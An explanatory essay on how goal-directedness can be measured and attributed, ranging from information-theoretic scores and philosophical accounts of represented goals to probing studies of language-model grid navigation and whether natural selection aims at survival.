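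probability of moving toward the cheese = *e*^β / (*e*^β + *e*^(−β)).

When β is 0, the model predicts a coin toss. As β rises, it predicts that the mouse will go the right way more and more reliably. We choose the β that best predicts the actual mouse, and then calculate

score = average log₂ (probability given to the mouse's choice) − log₂ ½.

If the mouse always goes toward the cheese, the best model gives that choice a probability of 1, so the score is 0 + 1 = 1 bit per step. If it goes the right way 75 per cent of the time, the best β is about 0.55, which makes the model predict 75 per cent as well. The score is then

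0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 + 1 = 0.19 bits.

If the mouse is right half the time, the best model is the coin toss itself, and the score is 0.

Fitting β stops us from penalising a clumsy mouse for not being an expert. A model that gave the 75 per cent mouse a 95 per cent chance of being right would score −0.14, worse than a coin toss. Fitting β also makes the units of utility irrelevant. If we doubled every utility, the best β would halve and the predictions would stay the same.

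(MacDermott and colleagues themselves use a mouse that is right 80 per cent of the time. It scores 0.28 bits, which they give as 0.19 because they use natural logarithms.)

The 75 per cent mouse is like Dennett's picture with a quarter of its dots wrong. In both cases the pattern saves about 0.19 bits per choice or dot, which comes to 170 bits over the picture's 900 dots. The evidence for the goal model also adds up with each choice. If the mouse makes 15 correct choices out of 20, those choices are about 14 times as probable under the goal model as under chance. If all 20 are correct, they are about a million times as probable.

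A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit per step. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the result is to be an accident. They note that anyone who dislikes it could give a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance. Without that change, a high score is evidence that the cheese matters to the mouse's behaviour, but only β shows whether the mouse approaches or avoids it.

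### Goals that a system can't affect

Suppose a rooster crows every day at dawn, and someone proposes that its goal is to make the sun rise. The crowing and the sunrise always occur together, but the rooster's score for this goal is zero.

The sun is equally likely to rise whether or not the rooster crows, so every way of behaving has the same expected utility, and there is only one level of success to model. The most random behaviour at that level is to toss a coin each morning and crow if it lands heads. The goal model is identical to the chance model, so it can't predict the rooster's behaviour any better. MacDermott and colleagues prove that this holds for any goal whose achievement doesn't depend on the system's choices.

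Achieving an easy goal also provides less evidence of purpose. In one experiment, a program moved across a small grid toward a target, next to a cliff and in a wind that sometimes blew it off course. The best strategy scored 37.8 when the target was one square but 18.9 when it was four squares, because more strategies would have done well with the larger target.

They then searched for the utility function that best predicted the program's moves, and the score stayed between about 32 and 35 regardless of the target's size. The program always headed for the nearest part of the target, so its behaviour fitted the narrower goal of reaching those squares. The best-fitting goal therefore differed from the one its strategy was designed to achieve optimally.

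The score can't always separate a means from an end, either. Suppose the mouse's movements affect its hunger only by determining whether it gets the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse then scores at least as high for getting cheese as for relieving its hunger, even if it wants the cheese only because it is hungry.

### Everything maximises something

Searching for the best-fitting goal is risky because some goal always fits. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. A robot that only twitches therefore perfectly maximises twitching in exactly that way, and a rock perfectly maximises staying where it is.

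McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a similar result for goals and beliefs together. We can interpret any system that always responds in the same way to the same sequence of events as believing that a single departure from its actual behaviour would permanently destroy its chance of success. Given that belief, its actual behaviour is the only rational choice. Watching the system for longer wouldn't rule this interpretation out, because the proof assumes that we already know how the system would respond to anything. They regard this as a challenge for attempts like Orseau's to tell agents apart by their behaviour.

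Describing a system as maximising a utility function is therefore uninformative until we restrict which functions are allowed. One way to do this is to count the length of the goal's description against it, as Yudkowsky did for preferences. If a mouse makes 20 random turns in an empty maze, the goal of making exactly those turns takes as many bits to specify as it saves in describing them. But if another mouse chooses cheese over three other objects 20 times in a row, the goal of getting cheese saves 40 bits, 2 for each choice among the four objects, and takes only 2 bits to specify.

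The length of a description depends on the language, since "cheese" can be stated briefly only in a language that has a word for it. But translating from one language to another adds a fixed length, which matters less as the evidence accumulates.

MacDermott and colleagues restrict the goal differently, by defining it over outcomes and leaving out the system's own actions. This excludes "making exactly those turns", but only if the outcomes don't record the turns. A utility function that depends on the mouse's entire route through the maze also depends on its actions.

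The simplest safeguard against descriptions tailored to past behaviour is to require new predictions. A utility function that rewards only the mouse's first 20 turns doesn't predict the twenty-first, but "it wants the cheese" does. If we move the cheese and the mouse follows, the goal description has correctly predicted behaviour it wasn't fitted to.

### More than one reading

These restrictions exclude the silliest goals but may leave several reasonable ones. McGregor and colleagues study the *as-if agent*, a system whose behaviour can be described as pursuing a goal, whether or not it has one. They think such a system generally has many permissible descriptions and consider this a strength of their approach.

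Suppose a man wants to tell his sister that their mother is ill. He leaves a note at her house, and she has a 90 per cent chance of finding it. If she doesn't, it will be because she is at work, so he then phones her office. We could say that he now believes the note has failed, or that he thinks it has probably succeeded but phones in case it hasn't. He would make the same call either way. McGregor and colleagues show that both kinds of belief are consistent with rational action when success is needed only once.

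We might try to choose between readings by examining how the system works. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) check whether we can interpret a simple machine's internal states as beliefs that change as Bayes' theorem requires, and its outputs as the best actions given those beliefs. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't directly see the state of the world.)

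In their example, the machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1. When the number is 0.5, the machine produces output 2, and a certain signal then changes the number to 0.648. Now imagine a hidden condition that is either present or absent, and interpret the number as the probability that it is present. In the decision problem that Biehl and Virgo use, output 2 changes this probability from 50 to 45 per cent. The signal occurs 90 per cent of the time when the condition is present and 40 per cent of the time when it is absent. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability should be

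(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648,

which is exactly the machine's new number. The match holds for its other states too, and its outputs are the best ones for the problem.

This check is demanding, since one wrong number would make it fail. But the hidden condition and the rewards are part of the interpretation. The machine never receives a reward, and its real surroundings might contain nothing like the hidden condition. Biehl and Virgo's method can show that an interpretation is consistent, but not that it is the only consistent one.

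Dennett accepted that there might be no single correct account even of a person's beliefs and desires. He imagined two observers, Jones and Brown, who predict a woman's behaviour from different accounts of what she believes and wants. One might expect her to order steak and the other lobster. When they disagree, each is sometimes right and treats the mistakes as noise, and over the years both predict her behaviour far better than chance. Dennett thought no deeper fact need determine which account described her real beliefs.

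### Is the score a fact about the system?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes the relation between a system and the model someone chose for it.

One of their weaker examples is a maze without cheese. They argue that wandering at random there is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, because no route is better than another. They acknowledge that MacDermott's measure gives every mouse in this maze a score of 0, but object that this makes all behaviour equally directed toward the cheese. It is equally directed only in the sense that none of it provides evidence of a goal. The mouse may still want cheese, just as Scheffler's cat may be waiting for a mouse that never comes. MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't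 mean there is no goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard's question about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, any food, or an end to its hunger. Experiments can distinguish some of these. If we replace the cheese with a nut and the mouse still comes, the goal was probably not cheese in particular. But we can always draw a finer distinction, and even if "cheese" scores high, "cheese that smells like this" could score higher. The grid experiment had the same problem, since the narrower target fitted better than the real one.

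They also consider two mice that compete for the same cheese. If one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, it could be because the other has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing. To choose well, each mouse has to predict a rival that is trying to predict it. Models of this kind quickly become too large to compute, and MacDermott's measure treats everything outside the system as a fixed environment.

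This is a serious practical limit, but something can be hard to calculate and still be a fact. We could also hold one mouse's habits fixed and score the other against them. We would have to state that the result applies only while those habits last.

The best reply to Rajcic and Søgaard is that a measurement can be relative and still objective. A train has one speed relative to the platform and another relative to a car on the road beside it, and neither depends on anyone's opinion. Similarly, once we specify the goal, the options and the circumstances, anyone who does the calculation correctly will get the same score for the mouse. If cheese predicts its movements better than chance does, that is a fact about the mouse, even if hunger also predicts them.

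If we accept the reply, we can no longer speak of *the* goal-directedness of a thing as if it were the thing's weight. The mouse can score at most 1 bit per step if we record only whether it goes left or right, but up to 2 bits if we distinguish four directions. MacDermott and colleagues add that two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if an early choice leads them into different surroundings. Scores are therefore comparable only when we have made the same choices in calculating them. Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to accept such measures as useful tools on roughly these terms, provided that researchers state their assumptions.

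Even a score that everyone agrees on measures only how well a goal predicts behaviour. Suppose a toy mouse contains only a list of rules: turn left if the cheese is on the left, and turn right if it is on the right. In the two-way test it scores 1 bit per step, the same as a hungry mouse that always finds the cheese. Orseau and colleagues' comparison would not classify the toy as goal-directed, because its list is at least as simple as any goal. But if the list were long enough to cover thousands of mazes, "it wants the cheese" would be the shorter description, even though the toy would still contain only a list.

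## Looking for a represented goal inside the system

We could look inside the toy mouse and the hungry one to tell them apart. The toy has its list, while the hungry mouse may have a *represented goal*, an internal state that stands for an end not yet reached and helps guide behaviour toward it. Many philosophers of mind think that a thing needs such a state to have a goal of its own.

Like one of Mayr's programs, a represented goal exists before the behaviour it explains. In *Function and Teleology*, Garson gives the example of someone whose thought of being healthy leads her to exercise. A represented goal would also settle what a system was aiming at when its behaviour leaves this open, as it often does when the system fails.

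### A mousehole without a mouse

Suppose Scheffler's cat is crouching at a hole that the mouse has left. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wrote that for a system to attain a goal, "some signals from the goal are necessary" at some time to direct it. The hole may still smell of mouse, but the mouse isn't there to send signals. This is the problem of the *missing goal-object*. Okasha mentions salmon whose native stream has dried up, and Tugby, in *Teleology*, mentions scientists who search for an element that doesn't exist. Plasticity doesn't help with these cases, because there can't be several routes to something that isn't there.

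The cat's crouching also fits more than one goal. Scheffler called this the "difficulty of multiple goals". Tugby gives the example of his baby son, who cried one night while both parents slept through it. The baby may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle. If having a goal consists only in behaving in certain ways, and the crying fits all three goals, then his parents couldn't have found out which one he had, because there is no fact about it.

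Seeing a system succeed doesn't fully show which goal it represented, because one action can have several results. When a cat catches a mouse, it has also caught a rodent, obtained a meal and emptied the hole.

One solution, which Tugby attributes to Fred Adams among others, is that the feedback comes from a representation of the target rather than the target itself. The cat has an inner state that stands for catching a mouse, and it can have this state even when there is no mouse. What the state stands for also determines which of the pounce's many results was the goal.

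### Wanting, and states that resemble wanting

Woodfield (1976) defended a version of this idea in *Teleology*. In his core case of pursuing a goal, an agent wants something and acts because it believes the action will help bring it about. The cat is after a mouse because it wants one and believes that crouching there is a way to get it. Wanting a mouse is a different state from wanting a bird, even if both make the cat crouch in the same way.

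Woodfield extended the concept to things that don't literally want anything, if their behaviour comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel objected that this doesn't fit a tadpole turning into a frog, because its genes may influence the outcome but don't resemble a belief or a desire in any useful sense. Okasha agrees with Nagel. Someone who requires a represented goal can reply that a tadpole doesn't have the goal of becoming a frog, although Mayr and Nagel both thought its development was clearly goal-directed.

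Nissen, in *Woodfield's Analysis of Teleology*, objects that people don't desire all their goals. For example, a clerk may work through a pile of forms without caring whether anyone ever finishes it. If we broaden "wanting" to cover the clerk, so that wanting an end just means having it as a goal, then wanting no longer explains what a goal is.

Okasha suggests that the inner state need not be a desire, or even conscious. Cognitive scientists often explain what parts of the brain do by supposing that those parts contain representations the animal is unaware of. An animal could have a state that represents an end, compare that end with how things are, and act to reduce the difference. But he says it remains unclear how many of the processes people call goal-directed work this way.

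Behaviour can be misleading about whether a system represents a goal. *Portia*, a hunting spider, makes long detours to reach its prey, even when the route takes the prey out of sight. It scans the terrain first, as if planning. According to Okasha, experiments show that it is following a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision. But a spider that follows such a rule might still remember what it is hunting, and other experiments suggest that *Portia* remembers what kind of prey it saw.

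### How learning can give a state its job

If we say that a state in the cat stands for a mouse, we also need to explain what makes it do so. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske starts his answer with the idea of an *indicator*. The rings in a tree trunk indicate the tree's age, and activity in a bird's brain can indicate that a certain butterfly is in front of it. But the rings don't represent the tree's age in Dretske's sense, because indicating it isn't their function.

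Learning can give an indicator a function. In one of Dretske's examples, a jay eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and vomits. The experience changes the jay's brain so that the state that indicates a monarch now makes the bird turn away. The state gained this influence because it indicates monarchs, since a state that indicated leaves would not have helped the jay avoid monarchs. Its function is now to indicate monarchs, but it can do so wrongly, as when the jay turns away from a viceroy, another species with similar markings.

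Dretske wanted to show that what a state means can help explain what an animal does. When a soprano shatters a glass by singing a word on a high note, the glass would have broken whatever the word meant. In the jay, by contrast, electrical activity moves the muscles, and it came to control them because of what it indicates. The activity gained this control through the jay's own experience, so Dretske thought the jay had its own reason for turning away.

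Dretske contrasted this with a thermostat, in which a metal strip bends as the temperature changes. The strip controls the boiler because its bending indicates the temperature, but an engineer connected it to the boiler. He thought instincts don't give an animal its own reasons either, because selection among its ancestors made the connections.

The jay's state is more like a belief than a goal. To explain goals, Dretske looked at what an animal finds rewarding. Hunger makes food rewarding to a rat, so the rat learns to repeat whatever led to food, and its hunger is therefore a desire for food. This account explains desire without presupposing it. But the problem of multiple goals also arises for this internal state. The food also supplies sugar, tastes sweet and fills the stomach, and Dretske still has to explain which of these the rat desires.

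### Thermostats, bacteria and a possible circle

Fred Adams held that the position of a thermostat's dial represents the target temperature. The dial's position fits the definition of a represented goal quite well. A dial at 20 stands for 20 degrees while the room is still at 15, it affects what the boiler does, and it would stay at 20 if the boiler broke. Tugby doubts that a device with nothing like a mind literally represents anything, and suspects that "represents" is a metaphor here. Dretske's theory gives a more specific reason to exclude the thermostat, which is that people gave the dial its meaning. By that reasoning, though, a thermostat that learned from its own successes and failures might have a goal of its own.

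The bacterium *E. coli* raises the opposite worry, that the requirement excludes too much. It keeps a brief chemical record of recent nutrient concentrations and compares that record with the current concentration. The record concerns where the cell has been, and nothing in the cell seems to represent the food-rich place where it tends to end up. If so, it has no represented goal, however reliably it finds food. Researchers who study animal behaviour can accept this, because they already use "goal-directed" in a narrow sense. Those who think a bacterium plainly seeks food will see this as a reason to reject the requirement.

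A further objection is that explaining goals by representations may be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that representations can be evaluated. For example, a belief can be false, and someone can carry out an instruction incorrectly. Many philosophers explain this by saying that a representation has a function that it can fail to perform. Garson points out that we then can't use representation to explain what a function is. If goals depend on representations, representations on functions, and functions on goals, we haven't explained any of the three.

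We can break the circle by denying that functions depend on goals. On the selected effects theory, a state's function depends on its history, which we can describe without mentioning goals. History then explains function, function explains representation, and representation explains goals. Nagel and Tugby can't give this reply, because they think functions depend on goals. The reply also implies that Swampman wants nothing on his first day, even if he goes straight to the fridge.

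Barandiaran and Rama instead base the possibility of error on an organism's need to maintain itself, so Swampman could have goals immediately. But then a representation in something that doesn't maintain itself, such as a chess program, would need another explanation.

### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists have a way to test for a represented goal without settling what representation is. They change how much an animal values an outcome, and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic design, *reward devaluation*, in 1981:

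1. Rats learn to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and also receive another kind whether they press or not.
2. With no lever available, the experimenters make some rats ill after they eat the kind they had earned, and others ill after they eat the free kind. Each group learns to avoid the kind that was followed by illness.
3. The lever returns, but pressing it no longer produces any pellets.

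The rats that had come to dislike the pellets they used to earn pressed the lever less than the others did. No pellets came during the test, so these rats couldn't have been learning that pressing now led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing produced those pellets, and that those pellets were bad. A rat with only the rule "press when there is a lever" would have kept pressing.

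In 1982 Adams found that this can change with practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 did not. For them, pressing had become a habit. It persisted because it had once brought food, so it might have a function on a historical account, but the rats weren't pressing to get the pellets. The effect of extra practice is less well established in people. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce it.

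According to Okasha, Dickinson also requires that the animal be sensitive to whether its action causes the reward. If food starts to depend on a different action, the animal must be able to learn this. Rats can, but Okasha considers the condition too strict, because an animal could act on something like a desire without being able to learn what each of its actions causes.

### Reading a network's map

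Researchers can inspect an artificial network much more thoroughly than a rat's brain, because they can record every number it computes. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* proposes looking inside a system for a compact representation of a goal and a process that searches for ways to achieve it. A program might get through a maze by such a search or by good rules of thumb, and behave much the same in either case.

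Some measures for artificial systems use only behaviour. In 2024, Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to recognise goal-directed policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). They made some policies by picking random goals and calculating the best way to achieve each, and others by choosing actions at random. The more a new policy resembled the first group, the more goal-directed they considered it. By this measure, a toy mouse following a long enough list of turns could count as goal-directed. They tested the method in very simple environments.

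In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, and examined its internals. They gave the model a text map of a grid showing its position, the walls and a goal square, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It chose one move at a time.

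On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3 per cent of the model's moves were the best available, compared with 78.7 per cent on 15 by 15 grids. More walls also led to more mistakes. But rotating a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, which suggests that it wasn't relying on a preference for particular directions.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. The model behaved a little like the well-practised rats that went on pressing the lever. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions may also have contributed, because they explained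 how to use keys even when there was no door.

The researchers looked inside the model using *probes*, small separate programs that learn to predict something from a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. One probe received some of the activations and the coordinates of a square, and predicted what was in that square. It was correct about 70 per cent of the time, and up to 75.7 per cent on 11 by 11 grids. A simpler, linear probe was correct 39.1 per cent of the time on those grids.

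The probe correctly labelled the goal square 83 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on grid size, but it also labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal. Its top prediction was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids.

If the model uses such a map, some of its wrong moves should be correct according to the map. About 87 per cent of its moves were best on the real grid, and 82.5 per cent were best on the decoded one. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of the wrong moves probably matched the decoded grid by chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid.

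Before each move, the model wrote out some reasoning. The probes gave different results for activations from just before and just after it:

| What the probe had to predict | Correct before reasoning | Correct after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What is in a square | 75% | 60% |
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| All of the next five moves | 7.3% | Less than 7.3% |

After reasoning, the model's next move was easier to decode, but the layout of the grid and longer plans were harder to decode. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from representing the surroundings toward choosing the next move. The probe's score of 7.3 per cent for predicting five moves is low, though random guessing would succeed only about 0.1 per cent of the time. Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because routes often continue in the same direction, so guessing the same move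 five times would do better.

### Changing the goal and nothing else

A probe can recover information that a system never uses. A thermostat's plastic casing expands slightly as the room warms, so we could read the temperature from the casing with a sensitive enough instrument. But the boiler responds to the metal strip, and would behave the same if we replaced the casing with one that didn't expand. A powerful probe may also do part of the calculation itself, by combining information that is scattered across a network.

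Arghal and colleagues therefore tried to change the model's moves by changing its activations. They took pairs of small grids that differed in the position of the goal or the model and had different best moves. While the model processed one grid, they replaced some of its activations with those from the other, a method called *activation patching*. Replacing the activations of one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts.

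Replacing every layer at once could change the model's answer if the replacement was made at the text describing the grid or immediately before the answer. But replacing the layers at the grid description is nearly the same as showing the model the other grid, and replacing them immediately before the answer is nearly the same as copying the other answer. Neither result shows that a represented goal guides the model.

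A narrower intervention has worked in a different network, which controlled a simulated mouse in a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues identified eleven groups of activations that tracked the location of the cheese. They could partly control where the mouse went by changing these activations, which is good evidence that the network used the cheese's location to steer.

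Being able to redirect a system by altering its internal state is not quite evidence of a represented goal, because we could also redirect a hungry person by lying about where the food is, which would change what they believe but not what they want. A better test would change what the system seeks without changing its information about its surroundings. If a mouse knew where both the cheese and a nut were, an experimenter would look for an internal state to alter so that the mouse went for the nut. The altered mouse should then find the nut in new mazes, and by new routes if something blocked its way.

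A similar test on a language model could keep the grid the same and change the symbol given as the goal in the instructions. The experimenter would find the activations that differ, transfer only those to a run with the original instructions, and see whether the model headed for the other symbol on new grids. A network trained only to reach cheese may have no separate goal state to find, because the same state could both represent where the cheese is and cause the network to go there.

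## Judging natural selection: is survival its purpose?

Natural selection has no brain or circuits in which anyone could look for a represented goal. Even so, people often call survival its purpose. They could mean any of four things:

1. Organisms try to survive.
2. Organisms' traits are for survival.
3. Natural selection aims at survival.
4. Something set up evolution as a whole for a purpose.

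A mouse running from a cat is evidence that organisms try to survive, and the history of the zebra's stripes is evidence that some traits are for survival. Both claims could be true even if natural selection produced mice and stripes without aiming at anything, just as a river can smooth stones without aiming to.

Some of the tests count against the claim that natural selection has an aim. Nothing in the process represents a goal. The process also has no selected effect, because it is not a copy of earlier processes that spread by doing the same thing. But selection might still count as goal-directed if it reliably reaches an end state, or if we can predict what it does from a goal. To apply those tests, we need to say what is supposed to survive.

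### Survival of what?

If survival is the purpose of natural selection, it can't be the survival of the individual organism. Selection favours a long life only when it leads to more offspring, and the male redback spider leaves more offspring when its mate eats it. If one type of animal lives for a year and leaves three young, it will replace a type that lives for ten years and leaves two.

Richard Dawkins, in Edge's *This Is My Vision Of "Life"*, describes natural selection as the differential survival of coded information (in practice, genes) that can influence its own chances of being replicated. This is a good description of what happens, but it doesn't identify a goal. Whichever genes became common, we could say afterwards that selection had been aiming at their survival.

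The claim is easier to test if we name the goal in advance. Two candidate goals for selection are to make a population as fit as possible and to keep it in existence.

### What Fisher's theorem shows

In 1930, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher seemed to have proved something like the first. According to his "fundamental theorem of natural selection", the rate at which fitness increases equals the genetic variance in fitness. Variance measures how much individuals differ and is never negative, so the theorem seems to imply that fitness can never fall.

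The beetles on dark soil show how it works. Ten per cent were dark and had an 80 per cent chance of living to breed, while the rest were pale and had a 40 per cent chance. If we use this chance as the measure of fitness, the average was 0.44. For organisms that inherit a trait exactly, the theorem can take the form

change in average fitness = variance in fitness / average fitness.

The variance in fitness is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.0144, and dividing it by the average fitness of 0.44 gives 0.033. That matches the rise in the beetles' average fitness from 0.44 to 0.473 in the next generation, in which 18 per cent were dark.

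The calculation assumes that a dark beetle's chances stay at 80 per cent. In 1972 George Price argued that Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that comes directly from selection altering how common each gene is, with the genes' effects on fitness held constant. The rest of the change, which includes the effects of changes in the surroundings, can be negative. If the birds learned to spot dark beetles, average fitness could fall even though selection's contribution was positive.

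The biologist Alan Grafen has drawn on Fisher's theorem to defend treating organisms as if they were designed to maximise their fitness. Even if he is right about what selection produces, it doesn't follow that selection has a goal of its own, or that populations get fitter over time.

### When selection lowers average fitness

Selection itself can make the surroundings worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

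Suppose that animals meet at random, that the payoffs are numbers of young, and that the young behave as their parent did. If a proportion *c* of the population cooperates, the average payoffs are:

cooperator: 3*c*

defector: 5*c* + (1 − *c*) = 1 + 4*c*

Defectors are always ahead, by 1 + *c*, so they always increase. But as they do, everyone meets fewer cooperators.

| Share who cooperate | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Population average |
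|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 1.40 | 1.29 |
| 0% | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Average fitness therefore falls from 3 to 1, and selection is the only cause.

Fisher's theorem still holds at every step. When half the population cooperates, cooperators leave 1.5 young each and defectors leave 3, so cooperators make up a third of the next generation. If the payoffs had stayed the same, the average number of young would have risen from 2.25 to 2.5, which is the increase the theorem gives. But with fewer cooperators, the payoffs drop to 1 and 2.33, and the average falls to 1.89.

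When defectors displace cooperators, selection can lower average fitness without anything going wrong in the process, so high average fitness can't be what selection always aims at. This doesn't show that selection usually lowers fitness. Cooperation does survive in nature, for example where cooperators mostly meet relatives who also cooperate.

The population's survival is no better a candidate for natural selection's purpose. Suppose a third of all young, of either type, die before they can breed. In a mixed population, defectors would still replace cooperators, even though a population of cooperators would double each generation and a population of defectors would shrink by a third each generation until it died out.

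### A fly that runs out of males

Something similar can happen to real animals. Okasha describes a variant of the X chromosome in the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* that destroys a male's Y-carrying sperm. Those sperm would have produced sons, so males with the variant have only daughters, all of whom inherit it. An ordinary male passes his X chromosome to only about half his young.

The variant can therefore spread even though it does not benefit the fly. If 90 per cent of males carried it and fathered as many young as other males, only 5 per cent of the next generation would be male. If all males carried it, the next generation would have no males and the population would die out.

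Tom Price, Gregory Hurst and Nina Wedell reported in 2010 that several laboratory populations of flies died out for lack of males when females were allowed to mate only once. Extinction was less likely when females could mate with more than one male, because males with the variant produce fewer working sperm and tend to lose when sperm compete. Multiple mating may help explain why wild populations survive.

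### A target or a filter?

If survival were selection's target, we would expect selection to change as extinction approached. But the X chromosome variant spreads no more slowly when the population is about to run out of males, because carriers' daughters still all inherit it.

When males are rare, each one fathers more young on average, so a gene on another chromosome that stopped the sperm-killing would spread through the additional sons. The population would then recover, which is why selection sometimes seems to save populations. But the gene would have spread because sons were leaving more offspring than daughters, not because the population was in danger. The mutation would also have to appear in time, and selection can't produce one when it is needed.

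Survival is better described as a filter than as the purpose of natural selection. Populations that die out leave no descendants, so every organism alive today comes from an unbroken line of organisms that reproduced. The same would be true of the survivors of any process, so we can't infer from it what goal, if any, the process had.

A filter can still have a more limited kind of target. In *Evolution is an observation not a process*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant maintains that evolution isn't tending toward anything, and another replies that it optimises for an objective that slowly changes. The reply fits the beetles, because as long as the soil stays dark and the birds keep hunting by sight, the population will become mostly dark from almost any starting mixture. If someone releases a thousand pale beetles, it will return to that state. By Flint's definition, the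 population and its surroundings are an optimising system. But the target is a dark population rather than survival, and a population could move just as reliably toward a state that destroyed it.

### Could selection be an agent with one goal?

Okasha holds that we can treat an organism as if it were an agent only if it has what he calls *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits all serve the same overall end. An ant carrying a liver fluke doesn't meet this requirement. He compares unity of purpose to the unity we expect of a person, whose goals should mostly fit together and whose actions should tend to further them.

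The fruit fly partly fails this condition too. Its courtship helps it reproduce, but the destruction of half its sperm benefits only the X chromosome. Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a mother mouse kill any of her pups that lack a copy. The gene could spread, but the mouse's goals couldn't explain the killing, because it would leave her with fewer surviving young.

Such conflicts are limited because organisms have ways of suppressing them. Normally, for example, each of an animal's two copies of a gene has an equal chance of getting into any sperm or egg. Neither copy can then spread at the expense of the other, and each spreads most by helping the whole animal to reproduce. Okasha concludes that treating organisms as agents captures a real pattern, though not one that holds everywhere.

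In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha distinguished treating organisms as agents from treating natural selection itself as the agent, as when people say that Mother Nature "prefers" one design to another. A unified goal is much harder to find in selection than in an organism. Someone with a single, fixed goal should rank the options consistently, but selection among male side-blotched lizards in California favors three types in turn, because whichever type is most common, another does better. Males with orange throats hold large territories and displace blue-throated males. Blue-throated males guard their mates and so keep out yellow-throated males. Yellow-throated males resemble females and sneak onto the orange-throated males' territories.

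We could consistently say that selection's goal is always to promote whatever does best against the current population, but this only restates what selection is. Unlike "the cat wants a mouse", it doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from how many young each type leaves.

Okasha takes Darwinism to rule out a goal-directed evolutionary process, while allowing that the products of evolution are goal-directed. Defining natural selection as differential reproduction that no purpose directs would not settle whether evolution has a purpose. If someone discovered that a designer had been steering evolution all along, we would just have to call the process something else. The definition would, however, clearly separate natural selection from the work of a pigeon breeder, who chooses which birds mate.

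### Trends in the history of life

The strongest scientific case for goals in evolution concerns long-term trends. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, argues that most of the large-scale trends biologists have proposed, such as increasing body size, would count as goal-directed if they really happened. He applies the same field theory he uses for torpedoes and bacteria, with a lineage as the guided entity and its ecology as the field that guides it.

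One of his examples is the white-throated rail, a bird from Madagascar. More than 130,000 years ago, some of these rails reached Aldabra, an island in the Indian Ocean that probably had no predators. They could safely feed and nest on the ground, and birds that flew may have risked being blown out to sea. Selection favoured birds that flew less, and the population became flightless. Then the sea rose, covered the island and wiped them out. After the island re-emerged, rails from Madagascar settled there again, and their descendants also became flightless.

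McShea sees both of Nagel's properties in this history. The lineage reached the same end state from two separate starts, which is plasticity. Random variation must have pushed it off course many times, and selection brought it back, which is recovery. He doesn't think any mind guided the rails or that flightlessness was inevitable.

McShea doesn't count trends as goal-directed if they happen by chance or follow from mathematics alone. Suppose the first birds were about as small as a bird can be. Even if later species were equally likely to evolve larger or smaller bodies, those at the lower limit could only get larger, so average size would rise. McShea counts this trend as goal-directed if the limit is physical, for instance if smaller birds couldn't survive. But an increase in the number of limbs from zero wouldn't count if the only limit was that no animal can have fewer than zero. The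 two averages could rise in the same way, so an observer couldn't tell from the trend alone which one was goal-directed.

Critics might complain that he has only restated natural selection in new words. He accepts this, and says he wants the restatement to show what natural selection has in common with other goal-directed systems. But if we accept his argument, the rails' goal was flightlessness rather than survival, and flightlessness left them unable to escape when the island flooded.

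Some of the trends McShea calls goal-directed don't depend on selection to drive them. In the virus that causes COVID-19, mutations tend to replace other letters of the genetic code with the letter U. The number of Us rises until they do enough harm for selection to stop the increase. McShea counts the movement toward that balance as goal-directed, though mutation drives it and selection opposes it.

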